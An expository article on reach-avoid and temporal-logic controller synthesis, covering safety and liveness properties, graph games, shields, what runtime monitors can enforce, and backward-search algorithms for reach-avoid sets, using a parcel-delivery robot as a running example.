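# Reach-avoid and temporal-logic synthesis: guaranteeing both safety and progress

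## Safety, liveness and the game between a controller and its environment

Reach-avoid synthesis and temporal-logic synthesis are two families of methods for building controllers with a proof that they behave correctly. A controller is any rule that picks a system's actions, such as a robot's planning software. The designer supplies a requirement and a model of how the system can move. An algorithm then either produces a controller that meets the requirement in every circumstance the model permits or proves that none exists. Reach-avoid methods handle one kind of requirement, which is to reach a target without touching a hazard on the way. Temporal-logic methods cover a wider range, including goals that the system has to reach repeatedly.

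Requirements of this sort combine prohibitions with a demand for progress. Either is often easy to satisfy alone, but designing a controller that satisfies both is hard. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can usually stay safe by staying still indefinitely, and that it could reach its goals more easily, at least in theory, by ignoring the safety constraints.

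### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels from a dock to a goal. It can be in six places.

| State | Place | Where the robot can go next | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | dock | D, J or S | controller |
| J | junction | D or T; or "cross", which leads to G if the door is open and leaves the robot at J if it is shut | controller picks the move, environment sets the door |
| G | goal | D | no choice |
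| S | shortcut | G or P | environment |
| T | trap | T, forever | no choice |
| P | pit | P, forever | no choice |

The environment is everything the controller does not choose. Here it sets the door at each step and decides where the shortcut leads. Strictly, a state consists of the robot's position and the door's setting, but the door matters only at J, so the letters stand for positions. The task is "never P, and G infinitely often", which means the robot must stay out of the pit and keep making deliveries forever.

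A trace is the infinite sequence of states that one run of the system produces. If the door is open whenever the robot tries it, the robot can produce the trace D, J, G, D, J, G, …, which has a delivery every third step. It produces the trace D, D, D, … if it never leaves the dock. By convention, a run that stops repeats its final state forever, so its trace is also infinite.

### Exact definitions

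Leslie Lamport introduced the informal distinction between safety and liveness in 1977. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happen. The definitions now in use come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats a property as the set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

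A set R of traces is a safety property if every violation shows after finitely many steps and cannot then be undone. Formally, for every trace σ outside R there is a number i such that following the first i states of σ with any infinite sequence β gives a trace outside R. "Never P" is a safety property because once the pit has appeared in a trace, no continuation can remove it.

R is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has an infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is in R. "G infinitely often" is a liveness property because any finite sequence can continue with G, G, G, … The good thing here is the infinite collection of visits to G, so it does not occur at any single moment. A violation does not occur at a single moment either, which limits what a runtime monitor can detect.

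Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Deliver within 100 steps" is one example, because by step 100 the delivery has either happened or not. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise lists "reach the target within 30 minutes" among its safety properties for a drone. Without a deadline, "eventually" could mean a billion years, and Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, concedes that liveness is useless in theory. He defends it on practical grounds, because proving that a program finishes eventually is easier than proving that it finishes by a given time, and a program that never finishes misses every deadline. He also warns that "A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties", so checking liveness can expose a model in which nothing happens.

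Safety and liveness also call for different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that shrinks during the run but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of steps left to the goal.

### Every property is safety plus liveness

Alpern and Schneider proved that one can split any property into a safety part and a liveness part, so that a trace is acceptable exactly when it satisfies both. Their proof is topological (safety properties are the closed sets of traces and liveness properties are the dense sets), but there is also a short elementary proof.

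Every property R is the intersection of a safety property C and a liveness property L. Let C be the set of traces whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some trace in R. C contains R, and it is a safety property because any trace outside C has a finite beginning that no trace in R shares, so every continuation of that beginning is also outside C. Let L consist of the traces in R together with all the traces outside C. Then a trace lies in both C and L exactly when it lies in R. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α lies in R, it also lies in L. Otherwise, every continuation of α lies outside C and therefore in L.

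For the robot's task, C is "never P", since any beginning without the pit can continue with G forever. L is "P at some point, or G infinitely often". This is slightly weaker than the task's "G infinitely often", but combining either one with C gives the same result.

This calculation relies on the definitions allowing the continuation β to be any sequence of states, including one the system could not produce. A robot in the trap can never get out, but D, J, T, G, G, G, … is still a sequence of states, so "G infinitely often" is a liveness property despite the trap. Liveness in this sense depends only on the requirement, so a requirement can be a liveness property even when the system can no longer satisfy it.

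Lamport defines a stricter condition, under which a safety property and a liveness property together are "machine closed" if every finite run that satisfies the safety property can be extended to an infinite run that satisfies both. In his example of a failure, two processes share a printer, and each raises a flag when it wants to print and then waits until the other's flag is down. The two never print at the same time, but if both raise their flags before either checks the other's, both wait forever. This deadlock violates no safety rule in the program, but the program allows no step out of it.

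In the robot example, the trap corresponds to that deadlock. If the safety property is "obey the table of moves, and never P" and the liveness property is "G infinitely often", the run D, J, T satisfies the safety property, but no legal completion of it contains even one delivery. If the designer instead writes the table of moves into the requirement R and then splits R as above, the safety half becomes "obey the table, never P and never T", and a run violates it at the step where it enters the trap.

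After a thousand steps at the dock D, or a million, the robot can still go to J, find the door open and deliver. There is no step at which waiting becomes a failure, so no safety property that the full task implies can exclude waiting forever.

The conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "eventually at D forever" and "eventually at G forever" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. The conjunction of two safety properties is always a safety property, though no controller may be able to meet it.

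### Temporal operators

Writing sets of traces out in words gets clumsy, and designers generally use linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its formulas are true or false at a position in a trace. They combine ordinary statements about the current state with a few operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next position.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later position.
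- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later position.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.

The letter G names both an operator and the goal state, so formulas use lower-case words for the robot's location. The word *goal* means that the robot is at G, and *pit* means that it is at P. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position.

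Operators can be nested. GF *goal* is true if, at every position in the sequence, the robot is at the goal or will visit it later, so it visits the goal infinitely often. The reverse order, FG *goal*, means that from some point on the robot stays at the goal forever, which the table of moves rules out. The whole task is G ¬*pit* ∧ GF *goal*, where ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". The same notation can express rules of movement. For instance, G(*goal* → X *dock*) means that the robot always returns from the goal to the dock in one step. Several X operators in a row can express short delays. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use them for a water tank whose inflow valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after it is switched.

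Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of a property that combines safety and liveness. The formula ¬*pit* U *goal*, which is the basic reach-avoid requirement, combines the safety property that the pit does not come before the goal with the liveness property that the goal eventually comes. Some authors use a weaker "until", under which φ U ψ also holds if φ holds forever and ψ never happens. A robot that stays parked at the dock forever satisfies the weak version of ¬*pit* U *goal* but not the strong one.

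### The game

A controller picks only its own moves and the environment supplies the rest of the trace, so the controller cannot simply choose an acceptable one. The problem of constructing a program that meets a given specification, or determining that none exists, goes back to Alonzo Church in 1957. According to *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025), work by McNaughton in 1966 and by Büchi and Landweber in 1969 began the use of automata and games to solve it.

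*Games on Graphs*, a textbook by Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), describes the game as two players moving a token along the edges of a graph forever. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge whenever the token is there. For the robot, the move "cross" takes the token from J to an intermediate vertex that belongs to the environment. That vertex has one edge to G (door open) and one back to J (door shut). The vertex S also belongs to the environment. A winning condition, which may be any temporal formula, determines which infinite plays the controller wins.

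A strategy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. It is winning from a state if every play that follows it from that state satisfies the condition, however the environment moves. The states from which the controller has a winning strategy form its winning region. A specification is realizable if some strategy meets it from the initial state against every permitted environment. In practice, one checks this by computing the winning region and testing whether it contains the initial state.

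Some strategies can choose each action from the current state alone, while others need memory. If the robot had to visit two goals infinitely often and chose between them at a single junction, a strategy that always made the same choice there would never visit the other goal again. The strategy would therefore need one bit of memory to record which goal the robot visited last.

Bertrand and colleagues give a theorem showing that, for all the conditions considered here, if the controller has no winning strategy from a state, the environment has one. The theorem relies on the players taking turns and seeing everything. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players move at once and neither has a winning strategy.

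The game is named after the form of its formula. If φ is a plain condition on the current state, then according to *Adapting Behaviors via Reactive Synthesis* (2021), G φ gives a safety game, F φ a reachability game and GF φ a Büchi game.

### What the robot can guarantee

For a requirement of the form "never P", the safe set is the set of states from which the controller can avoid P forever. A backward search finds it by starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding every state from which, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond with a move into the set collected so far. When there are no more states to add, the remaining states form the safe set. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this takes time linear in the size of the graph.

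For the robot, the search starts with P. It then adds the shortcut S, even though S might lead straight to the goal, because the controller has no choice there and the environment, which counts as an opponent, can pick the pit. The next round adds nothing, because D has a move to itself, J has a move to D, G leads only to D, and T leads only to itself. The safe set is therefore {D, J, G, T}.

T belongs to the safe set, as D does, because nothing can push a trapped robot into the pit. But a trapped robot can never reach the goal either. At D the robot has better options, but the strategy "stay at D" is also safe, and a robot that follows it makes no deliveries. If "never P" is the only requirement, a robot that delivers all day, one parked at the dock and one stuck in the trap are equally good.

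Adding GF *goal* to the condition makes the winning region empty, so the task is unrealizable from every state. A hostile environment can shut the door every time the robot tries to cross and send it into the pit every time it takes the shortcut. It can limit even a robot that starts at G to one delivery. From D, J and G, the robot could still deliver forever without harm if the environment cooperated. The usual remedy is to assume that the door is open infinitely often. Under that assumption, the robot can meet the task from D by going to J and trying to cross until it succeeds. The GR(1) fragment of temporal logic is designed for such conditional specifications.

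Safety games are also useful when another policy, typically one trained by reinforcement learning, picks the actions. A shield checks those actions at runtime and changes the ones that break the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from the safety specification and a coarse model of the environment, and it interferes only when an action would make a violation possible. This can happen well before any danger is visible. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to start braking long before the edge, while it can still stop.

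For the robot, a shield against the pit blocks only the step from D to S. It still lets the policy move from J into the trap or wait at the dock indefinitely. Shields that keep the goal attainable or force progress towards it need more than the safe set.

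## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside another program, the target, and checks each action before the target carries it out. Firewalls and memory protection work this way, as does a shield, whose target is the policy that picks the robot's moves. *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) describes enforcement as an extension of runtime verification. A verification monitor only reports whether a run has satisfied or violated the requirement, whereas an enforcement monitor changes the run to avoid a violation. A monitor can never report either verdict for "G infinitely often", because any finite run could still go on to satisfy or violate it.

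### Why halting enforces only safety

The case against enforcing liveness at runtime has three premises:

1. At any moment, the monitor has observed only a finite beginning of the run.
2. No finite beginning violates a liveness property beyond repair.
3. All the monitor can do is halt the target.

The monitor therefore never has grounds to halt a run, because the run might still have met the requirement. Halting can also prevent the good event. If a monitor halts a robot that has waited at the dock for a thousand steps, the robot will never deliver.

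Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives a precise version of this argument. The monitors in question observe the target's steps, have no information about its code or its possible futures, and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone. A ban on leaking a secret fails this test, because whether one variable reveals another depends on the values it takes in other possible runs.
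- If a finite run is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it. The target may stop at any step, so the monitor cannot let an unacceptable beginning through in the hope that the target will mend it.
- If an infinite run is unacceptable, so is some finite beginning of it, since the monitor has to reject the run at some finite step.

Every policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. If a liveness property also meets them, no finite run is unacceptable, because every finite run has an acceptable continuation, and so no infinite run is unacceptable either. The only liveness property a halting monitor can enforce is therefore the trivial one that every run satisfies.

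In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a payment. A monitor can block every action by the seller except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller could still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could block every move from the junction J except "cross", but the robot could still stop there.

### Monitors that insert and suppress actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker drop the assumption that a monitor can only halt the target program. They model a stronger monitor as an edit automaton, a state machine that reads the actions the target requests and outputs the actions that take place. At each step it either inserts an action into the output or suppresses the target's current request. To let a request through, it inserts the requested action and then suppresses the request. To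 halt the target, it suppresses every request from then on.

Enforcement must be sound and transparent. It is sound if every output satisfies the property, and transparent if the monitor leaves alone any run that already satisfies it. A weaker version of transparency allows the monitor to substitute an equivalent run.

Edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. P is a renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

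P(σ) ⇔ P(σ′) for infinitely many finite beginnings σ′ of σ.

An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points where it would be acceptable to stop. An edit automaton can enforce any renewal property if the empty run satisfies it and an algorithm can decide which finite runs do. The automaton holds back the monitored program's actions until the whole run so far is acceptable, then releases them and repeats the process.

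One of their examples is the liveness property that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. Suppose the program asks to read a file, write to it, run the audit and then read again.

| Target requests | Monitor is holding | Monitor outputs |
|---|---|---|
| read | read | nothing |
| write | read, write | nothing |
| audit | nothing | read, write, audit |
| read | nothing | read |

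After the audit, every longer prefix of the run is acceptable, so the monitor passes each action on immediately. If the program never attempts an audit, the monitor never releases anything. The output is the empty run, which counts as acceptable, so the monitor has enforced "eventually audit" even though no audit has happened.

Every safety property is a renewal property, but only some liveness properties are. The requirement that a program eventually release every resource it acquires is a liveness property that isn't. A program might acquire resources 1 and 2, release 1, acquire 3, release 2, acquire 4, and so on forever. It eventually releases every resource, but after its first step it always holds at least one. No finite beginning of this run except the empty one satisfies the requirement, so an edit automaton that waited for one that did would hold back the entire run.

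The robot's task qualifies. A finite run is acceptable here if it avoids the pit and is either empty or ends at G. An infinite run then has infinitely many acceptable beginnings exactly when it avoids the pit and makes infinitely many deliveries. So in theory an edit automaton can enforce the whole task by holding back the robot's moves until the robot has made a delivery.

### What happens to a bad run

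The impossibility of that last step is the more serious problem for robots, but the theory also has an internal weakness. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found it when they tried, as an exercise, to prove that an edit automaton published by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker enforced its policy. The automaton supervises a market in which anyone who takes apples must pay for the same number. If a customer takes an apple and then starts browsing, the automaton suppresses the taking, issues a warning and lets trade continue.

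The earlier paper contained a general recipe for building an edit automaton from a policy. Bielova and Massacci applied it to the market policy and got a machine that behaved differently from the published automaton. For a customer who takes one apple, browses, pays for two apples and takes two, the published automaton outputs a warning followed by the valid purchase. The machine built from the recipe outputs nothing, because it releases only the longest acceptable beginning of a run, which is empty here.

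Both machines meet the definition of enforcement, since transparency restricts only what a monitor does to runs that were already acceptable. A designer who relies on the theorem may therefore get a monitor that cuts bad runs short instead of repairing them as intended. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) gives an extreme case. If a monitor may delete any action from any run and still count as transparent, it can always output the empty run and so enforce every property that the empty run satisfies. Khoury and Hallé take this as a reason to look for a stricter definition.

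### Actions that a monitor cannot hold back

Holding actions back works only if the target can carry on as though they had happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for actions that need a response from outside. For example, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the target to receive the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. A monitor also cannot insert some actions, for instance because it lacks a secret key.

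Physical movement has the same problem. Whether the robot gets through the door depends on the door's setting when it tries, so the monitor cannot determine whether a delivery will follow until it has let the robot go to J and cross. The monitor can block a move, but it cannot store ten moves and replay them after they have been shown to lead to a delivery.

*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors that must return a result to the target for every action can still enforce more than the safety properties, including some nontrivial liveness properties. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) presents a model in which the monitor can change results as well as actions. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* adapts a special class of edit automata to networks of industrial controllers that an attacker may have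 compromised.

There are also events that a monitor cannot prevent at all. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent by terminating the system, from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. With this distinction, even some safety properties turn out to be unenforceable. They compare two rules:

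- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this, because the event that completes the violation is a clock tick.

A monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. Every violating run must have a finite beginning that has no acceptable continuation and does not end in an action the monitor can only observe. The empty run must be acceptable, and an algorithm must be able to decide which finite runs can begin an acceptable one. For policies that a finite-state automaton can describe, an algorithm can check whether these conditions hold and, if they do, build the monitor.

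By this standard, a monitor cannot exactly enforce even "never P" for the robot. The monitor can block the step from D to S, but not the steps after S. A run that starts with D, S can still continue safely to G, so transparency requires the monitor to let the robot enter the shortcut. The shield against the pit blocks the step from D to S. In effect it enforces the stronger rule "never S", so it also blocks runs in which the shortcut would have led to a delivery.

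Khoury and Hallé refine the distinction into four kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Can the monitor insert it? | Can the monitor block it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Insertable | yes | no | a delay before the system processes a request |
| Suppressible | no | yes | sending an email |
| Observable | no | no | a clock tick |

The earlier theorems become special cases. If every action is suppressible, a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties, as in Schneider's setting. If every action is controllable, it can enforce the renewal properties, plus a corner case in which only one acceptable continuation remains and the monitor can produce it alone. If every action is only observable, it can enforce only the property that every run satisfies. Giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces what it can enforce.

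A monitor can use the hold-and-release method only if it can control every action it has to hold back. A monitor that can drive the robot controls the robot's moves but not the door's response, which always comes between one delivery and the next. The delivery task is therefore a renewal property that the method cannot enforce.

### Deadlines

Adding a deadline also avoids this argument, because "reach G within N steps" is a safety property. A monitor can then act on the deadline, but its action may not produce a delivery.

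Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than some maximum time. If the limit is in seconds, a halting monitor cannot enforce it, because time goes on after the target stops. If the limit is in execution steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the target before the limit is reached, but then nobody gets the resource. Likewise, a monitor could keep the robot from missing its deadline by freezing it at the dock just before step N, but only if halting stops the step count. If a stopped run is treated as repeating its final state forever, the count continues and the robot misses the deadline.

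To complete a delivery, the controller has to steer the robot to G and start early enough. A backward calculation finds the states from which it can succeed. The calculation starts with the set {G} and, N times, adds every state from which the controller can force the next state into the set. In the robot example this adds nothing, because the environment can keep the robot out of G from both J and S, and D leads only to D, J and S. The specification is therefore unrealizable from D for every N if the door behaves adversarially.

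Assuming that the door is open infinitely often makes the task realizable without a deadline, but not with a deadline of N steps, because the door can stay shut for the first N steps and still be open infinitely often afterwards. Meeting the deadline requires a stronger assumption, such as that the door never stays shut for more than k steps in a row. The robot can then reach G from D within k + 2 steps, using one step to get to J, at most k on failed attempts and one to cross. The designer has to know k to choose N well, because no controller can meet the specification if N is below k + 2, and the robot may spend most of its time idle if N is far above that.

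### When the monitor has a model and can choose moves

Schneider's theorem does not cover monitors with information about the target's possible futures, and Schneider left open how much power such information would add. Khoury and Hallé extend their characterization to a monitor with a model of which runs are possible. The robot's table of moves is such a model. It shows that no continuation of a run through T can satisfy the specification, which justifies blocking the move from J to T. It still provides no basis for halting a robot that is waiting at the dock.

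To rule out waiting forever, the monitor has to choose moves itself, and it will sometimes override a policy that would have delivered anyway. Suppose the policy keeps the robot at D forever. If the monitor never intervenes, the robot never delivers. If it intervenes after n steps, it would also override a policy that waits n steps and then keeps delivering, because the two runs are identical up to that point. A monitor that cannot hold moves back therefore cannot guarantee both strict transparency and progress.

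A monitor that can choose moves acts as the controller in a game where the environment determines the door's setting and the outcome of the shortcut. It can guarantee the requirement from a given state exactly when it has a winning strategy from that state. Whether it has one depends on the model and the assumptions about the environment, and such a monitor can enforce some liveness requirements. If the door is open infinitely often, the monitor can guarantee endless deliveries from D. It blocks the moves to S and T, lets the policy choose freely among the other moves for a fixed number of steps after each delivery, and then takes the robot to J and keeps trying to cross until it succeeds. If the door may stay shut forever, no monitor can enforce the task, however much control it has over the robot.

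## The reach-avoid set, and why it is not safety plus reachability

The reach-avoid set is the winning region for "reach the target without touching the hazard on the way." It can differ from the intersection of two simpler sets, the states from which the controller can stay safe and the states from which it can reach the target. That intersection can include states from which the task is impossible and omit states from which it is possible.

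### Definitions

Let *Target* and *Hazard* be two sets of states. Let f be a controller strategy, and let σ be any trace that can result when the controller follows f from the state s. The states of σ are σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, with σ₀ = s.

- s is in the safe set if ∃f ∀σ ∀i: σᵢ ∉ *Hazard*.
- s is in the reach set if ∃f ∀σ ∃i: σᵢ ∈ *Target*.
- s is in the reach-avoid set if ∃f ∀σ ∃i: σᵢ ∈ *Target*, and σⱼ ∉ *Hazard* for every j ≤ i.

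Hsu and colleagues define the three sets for a controller that acts alone, so their definitions have no "for every σ". *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) studies systems that change continuously over time and includes an opponent, such as wind acting on an aircraft.

The third definition also requires avoiding the hazard at the moment of arrival, so reaching a state that is both target and hazard does not count as a success. The formula ¬*pit* U *goal* would accept such a state, but the robot's pit and goal are different places, so the definition and the formula agree here. Neither restricts what happens after arrival.

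### Two counterexamples

In both of these graphs, t is the target, h is the hazard, and the controller makes every move.

| Graph | Moves | Start | In the safe set? | In the reach set? | In the reach-avoid set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to a or h; h to t; t to t | a | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | b to t; t to h; h to h | b | no | yes | yes |

In graph 1, the controller can stay safe by remaining at a, and it can reach the target by going through h, but no strategy does both. The reach-avoid set requires a single f, whereas the intersection of the other two sets allows a different f for each.

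In graph 2, every trace from b hits the hazard at the second step, so b is not in the safe set. But the robot reaches the target at the first step, which is enough to satisfy the reach-avoid requirement.

Reaching the target one step before entering the hazard can be the desired outcome, because the "hazard" may be forbidden only for a while. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a position where any conflicting traffic could see it. The visible position is the target and the intersection is the hazard, which the car is supposed to enter afterwards.

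Their running example is more extreme. A particle moves upwards at a constant speed and can steer only sideways. It has to reach a box without hitting an obstacle or leaving a rectangular region. Since it cannot stop, it will eventually leave the region however it steers. The safe set is therefore empty, and so is its intersection with any other set, even though the particle can reach the box from many starting points.

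A possible repair is to compute the safe set first, delete everything outside it, and then look for routes to the target in what remains. This gives the right answer for graph 1, because it deletes h. It still rejects b in graph 2, because it requires the system to reach the target and then stay safe forever. Designers often want that, but it is a stricter specification than reach-avoid.

### Working backwards from the target

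For a finite game, a backward search computes the reach-avoid set directly. The search uses the controllable predecessor of a set X, written Cpre(X), which is the set of states from which the controller can force the next state into X. A state is in Cpre(X) if the controller moves there and has at least one move into X, or if the environment moves there and all of its moves lead into X.

1. Let W₀ be the target states that are not hazards.
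2. Given Wᵢ, form Wᵢ₊₁ by adding every hazard-free state in Cpre(Wᵢ).
3. Stop when a round adds nothing. The last set, W, is the reach-avoid set.

The search must stop, because every round except the last adds at least one state and there are only finitely many. It also finds every state from which the controller can succeed. If the controller moves at a hazard-free state outside W, every move leads outside W, since otherwise the search would have added the state. If the environment moves there, at least one move leads outside W. The environment can therefore keep the play outside W forever or until it hits a hazard, and the controller fails in both cases.

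If there are no hazards, W is the reach set, which game theorists call the attractor of the target.

A faster version avoids rescanning the whole graph in every round by keeping a counter, for each environment state, of its moves that do not yet lead into the set. Whenever a state joins the set, the algorithm looks at the moves that lead into it. If such a move comes from a hazard-free controller state, that state joins too. If it comes from an environment state, the counter drops by one, and the state joins when its counter reaches zero, unless it is a hazard. The algorithm examines each move only once, so its running time is linear in the number of moves. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, prove the same linear bound for "until" requirements in general. Fijalkow (2026), in the *Introduction* to the published edition of *Games on Graphs*, calls the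 linear-time algorithm for reachability the most fundamental result in the book.

A move in the graph sometimes represents a stretch of physical motion, and the robot could pass through a pit even if the move starts and ends in good states. The version of the search in *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) therefore checks that each action ends inside the current set and that nothing along the way touches the hazard.

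### A single delivery

Suppose the delivery robot has to visit G only once, without falling into the pit first. The target is {G} and the hazard is {P}, so W₀ = {G}.

As in the search with a deadline, the first round adds no states to W, because the environment can keep the robot out of G from both J and S. The search stops with W = {G}, so the robot can guarantee a delivery only if it is already at the goal.

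The safe set is {D, J, G, T}. The reach set is also {G}, because a robot in the pit never gets out, so its intersection with the safe set happens to give the right answer here. The intersection gives the wrong answer if the pit has a ramp up to G. The robot can then guarantee that it reaches G by taking the shortcut, whether or not it falls in. A search that ignores the hazard adds P in the first round, S in the second, D in the third and J in the fourth, so the intersection of the reach set and the safe set becomes {D, J, G}.

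The reach-avoid set is still {G}. The search rejects P in the first round because P is a hazard, so S never qualifies, and neither do D and J. A designer who relied on the intersection would wrongly conclude that the robot could deliver safely from the dock. It could only wait there safely or deliver by a route that might go through the pit.

### Layers and progress

The search also assigns a layer number to each state it adds. This is the round in which the state was added, with the states of W₀ in layer 0. From layer i, the controller can reach the target in at most i steps by always moving to a lower layer. Every controller state above layer 0 has such a move, or the search would not have added it in that round. At an environment state above layer 0, every move leads to a lower layer. The layer number therefore falls at every step until it reaches 0. The play never touches a hazard, because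 the search never added one.

This number is the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs. It is also the best bound available, because the set after i rounds contains all the states from which the controller can force arrival within i steps, as Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) explain for games without hazards in *Generalised Reachability Games*. The search with a deadline of N steps is therefore the same search stopped after N rounds.

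On a finite graph with n states, a controller that can force arrival can therefore do so within n − 1 steps, so allowing more time does not help. On an infinite graph, there may be no such bound. For example, if the environment can pick any whole number and make the robot wait that many steps, the robot always arrives, but no deadline set in advance can be guaranteed.

To get more than one layer in the robot example, suppose the door never stays shut for more than one step. The game now needs two copies of the junction, J₁, where the door has just been shut and so must be open at the next attempt, and J₀, where it may be shut at the next attempt.

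| State | Layer | Move that lowers the number |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | none needed |
| J₁ | 1 | cross, which leads to G |
| J₀ | 2 | cross, which leads to G or J₁ |
| D | 3 | go to the junction, which leads to J₀ or J₁ |

S and T never join. The robot can therefore guarantee a delivery from the dock within three steps, which matches the earlier bound of k + 2 for k = 1.

Knowing that D is in the reach-avoid set does not tell the robot what to do there. The move "stay at D" leads to a state in the set, so a controller that only avoided leaving the set could wait at the dock forever, even though it could deliver within three steps at any time. Requiring each move to lower the layer number rules this out, because staying at D keeps the number at 3.

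Fu, Tanner and colleagues (2012) draw the same distinction in *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference*. They first define a strategy that allows any action that keeps the play inside the attractor, and note that it keeps a win possible but does not guarantee one. They then restrict the strategy to actions that lead to the attractor's next layer down, and prove that the restricted strategy wins within k rounds from layer k.

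An implementation can lose this property if it overwrites the move stored for a state. When D first joins the set, the only move that justifies adding it is the one to the junction. One round later, "stay at D" also leads into the set, so a program that replaces the stored move with any move that currently leads into the set might store "stay at D" instead. The program should therefore keep the move it found in the round when the state joined. The reachability algorithm in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) records the state-action pairs from every round, so it has the information to do this.

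The bound also depends on the graph being correct. Fu and colleagues study a robot that has to learn how its opponent can move. Until then, it computes layers for a hypothetical game, and a move that looks like progress may take it out of the true attractor. From there, a fully informed opponent can always stop it from winning.

### Adding states and removing them

The earlier search for the safe set runs in the other direction. It starts with all the hazard-free states as candidates and repeatedly removes any not in the controllable predecessor of the remaining set. Alur and colleagues combine the two loops in one algorithm. It starts with every state and removes some for "always", and starts with no states and adds some for "until".

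Each loop ends at a fixed point, which is a set that another round would leave unchanged. The safe set is the greatest fixed point of one equation, meaning its largest solution, and the reach-avoid set is the least fixed point, or smallest solution, of another:

- Safe set: the largest X with X = Cpre(X) \ *Hazard*.
- Reach-avoid set: the smallest X with X = (*Target* ∪ Cpre(X)) \ *Hazard*.

The backslash means "without". Papers often write ν for a greatest fixed point and μ for a least one. For example, *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) writes the reach set as μX. *Target* ∪ Cpre(X).

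The choice of solution matters. The empty set also solves the first equation, so a loop that tried to build the safe set by adding states to the empty set would never add any. For the original robot with the hostile door, the second equation has three solutions: {G}, {D, J, G} and {D, J, G, T}. In the two larger sets, D qualifies because it has a move to itself and is already in the set.

This reasoning is circular, but it still works for safety, because a robot that can always stay where it is or move to another safe state does stay safe forever. It doesn't work for progress, because a robot that follows it around the circle never reaches G. Building the set up from the target excludes such circles, since a state can join only because of states that joined before it. The largest solution, {D, J, G, T}, is the winning region for the weak version of "until", which a robot parked at the dock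 satisfies.

The direction also determines whether the partial result is usable when a program runs out of time. An unfinished reach-avoid search may have missed some states, but the controller can succeed from every state it has found, whereas the states left in an unfinished safe-set search may include unsafe ones, so that result doesn't guarantee safety.

A recurring goal needs a least fixed point nested inside a greatest one. The least fixed point ensures that the robot makes progress on each trip to G, and the greatest ensures that it can always start another trip.

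## Value functions for reach-avoid problems and how they are learned

The backward search works through a list of states, so it needs a finite graph. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can list every combination. For such systems, designers compute a value function, which gives each state a number for the best outcome the controller can force from there. A value of zero or more means the controller can reach the target without touching the hazard.

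### Scoring a trace

The score combines two margins. The target margin r(s) is zero or more exactly when s is in the target, and the hazard margin q(s) is zero or more exactly when s is outside the hazard. Signed distances are a common choice. For a parking car, r could be the distance to the edge of the parking area, positive inside and negative outside, and q could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, negative if the car overlaps it. Some papers, including those by Hsu and colleagues and by Margellos and Lygeros, use the opposite signs, so their formulas have maxima where the ones below have minima.

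A trace σ gets the payoff

max over i of min{ r(σᵢ), q(σ₀), q(σ₁), …, q(σᵢ) }.

For each possible arrival time i, the minimum is the worst of the target margin at that time and the hazard margins up to then. The maximum then picks the best arrival time. Once the robot has touched the hazard, a negative q stays in the minimum for every later i, so reaching the target afterwards cannot make up for it. What happens after the best arrival time does not affect the payoff.

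The payoff is therefore zero or more exactly when the trace succeeds, with one exception. If the robot gets ever closer to the target without reaching it, the payoff is a limit that is not attained at any time, and it can be zero even though the robot fails.

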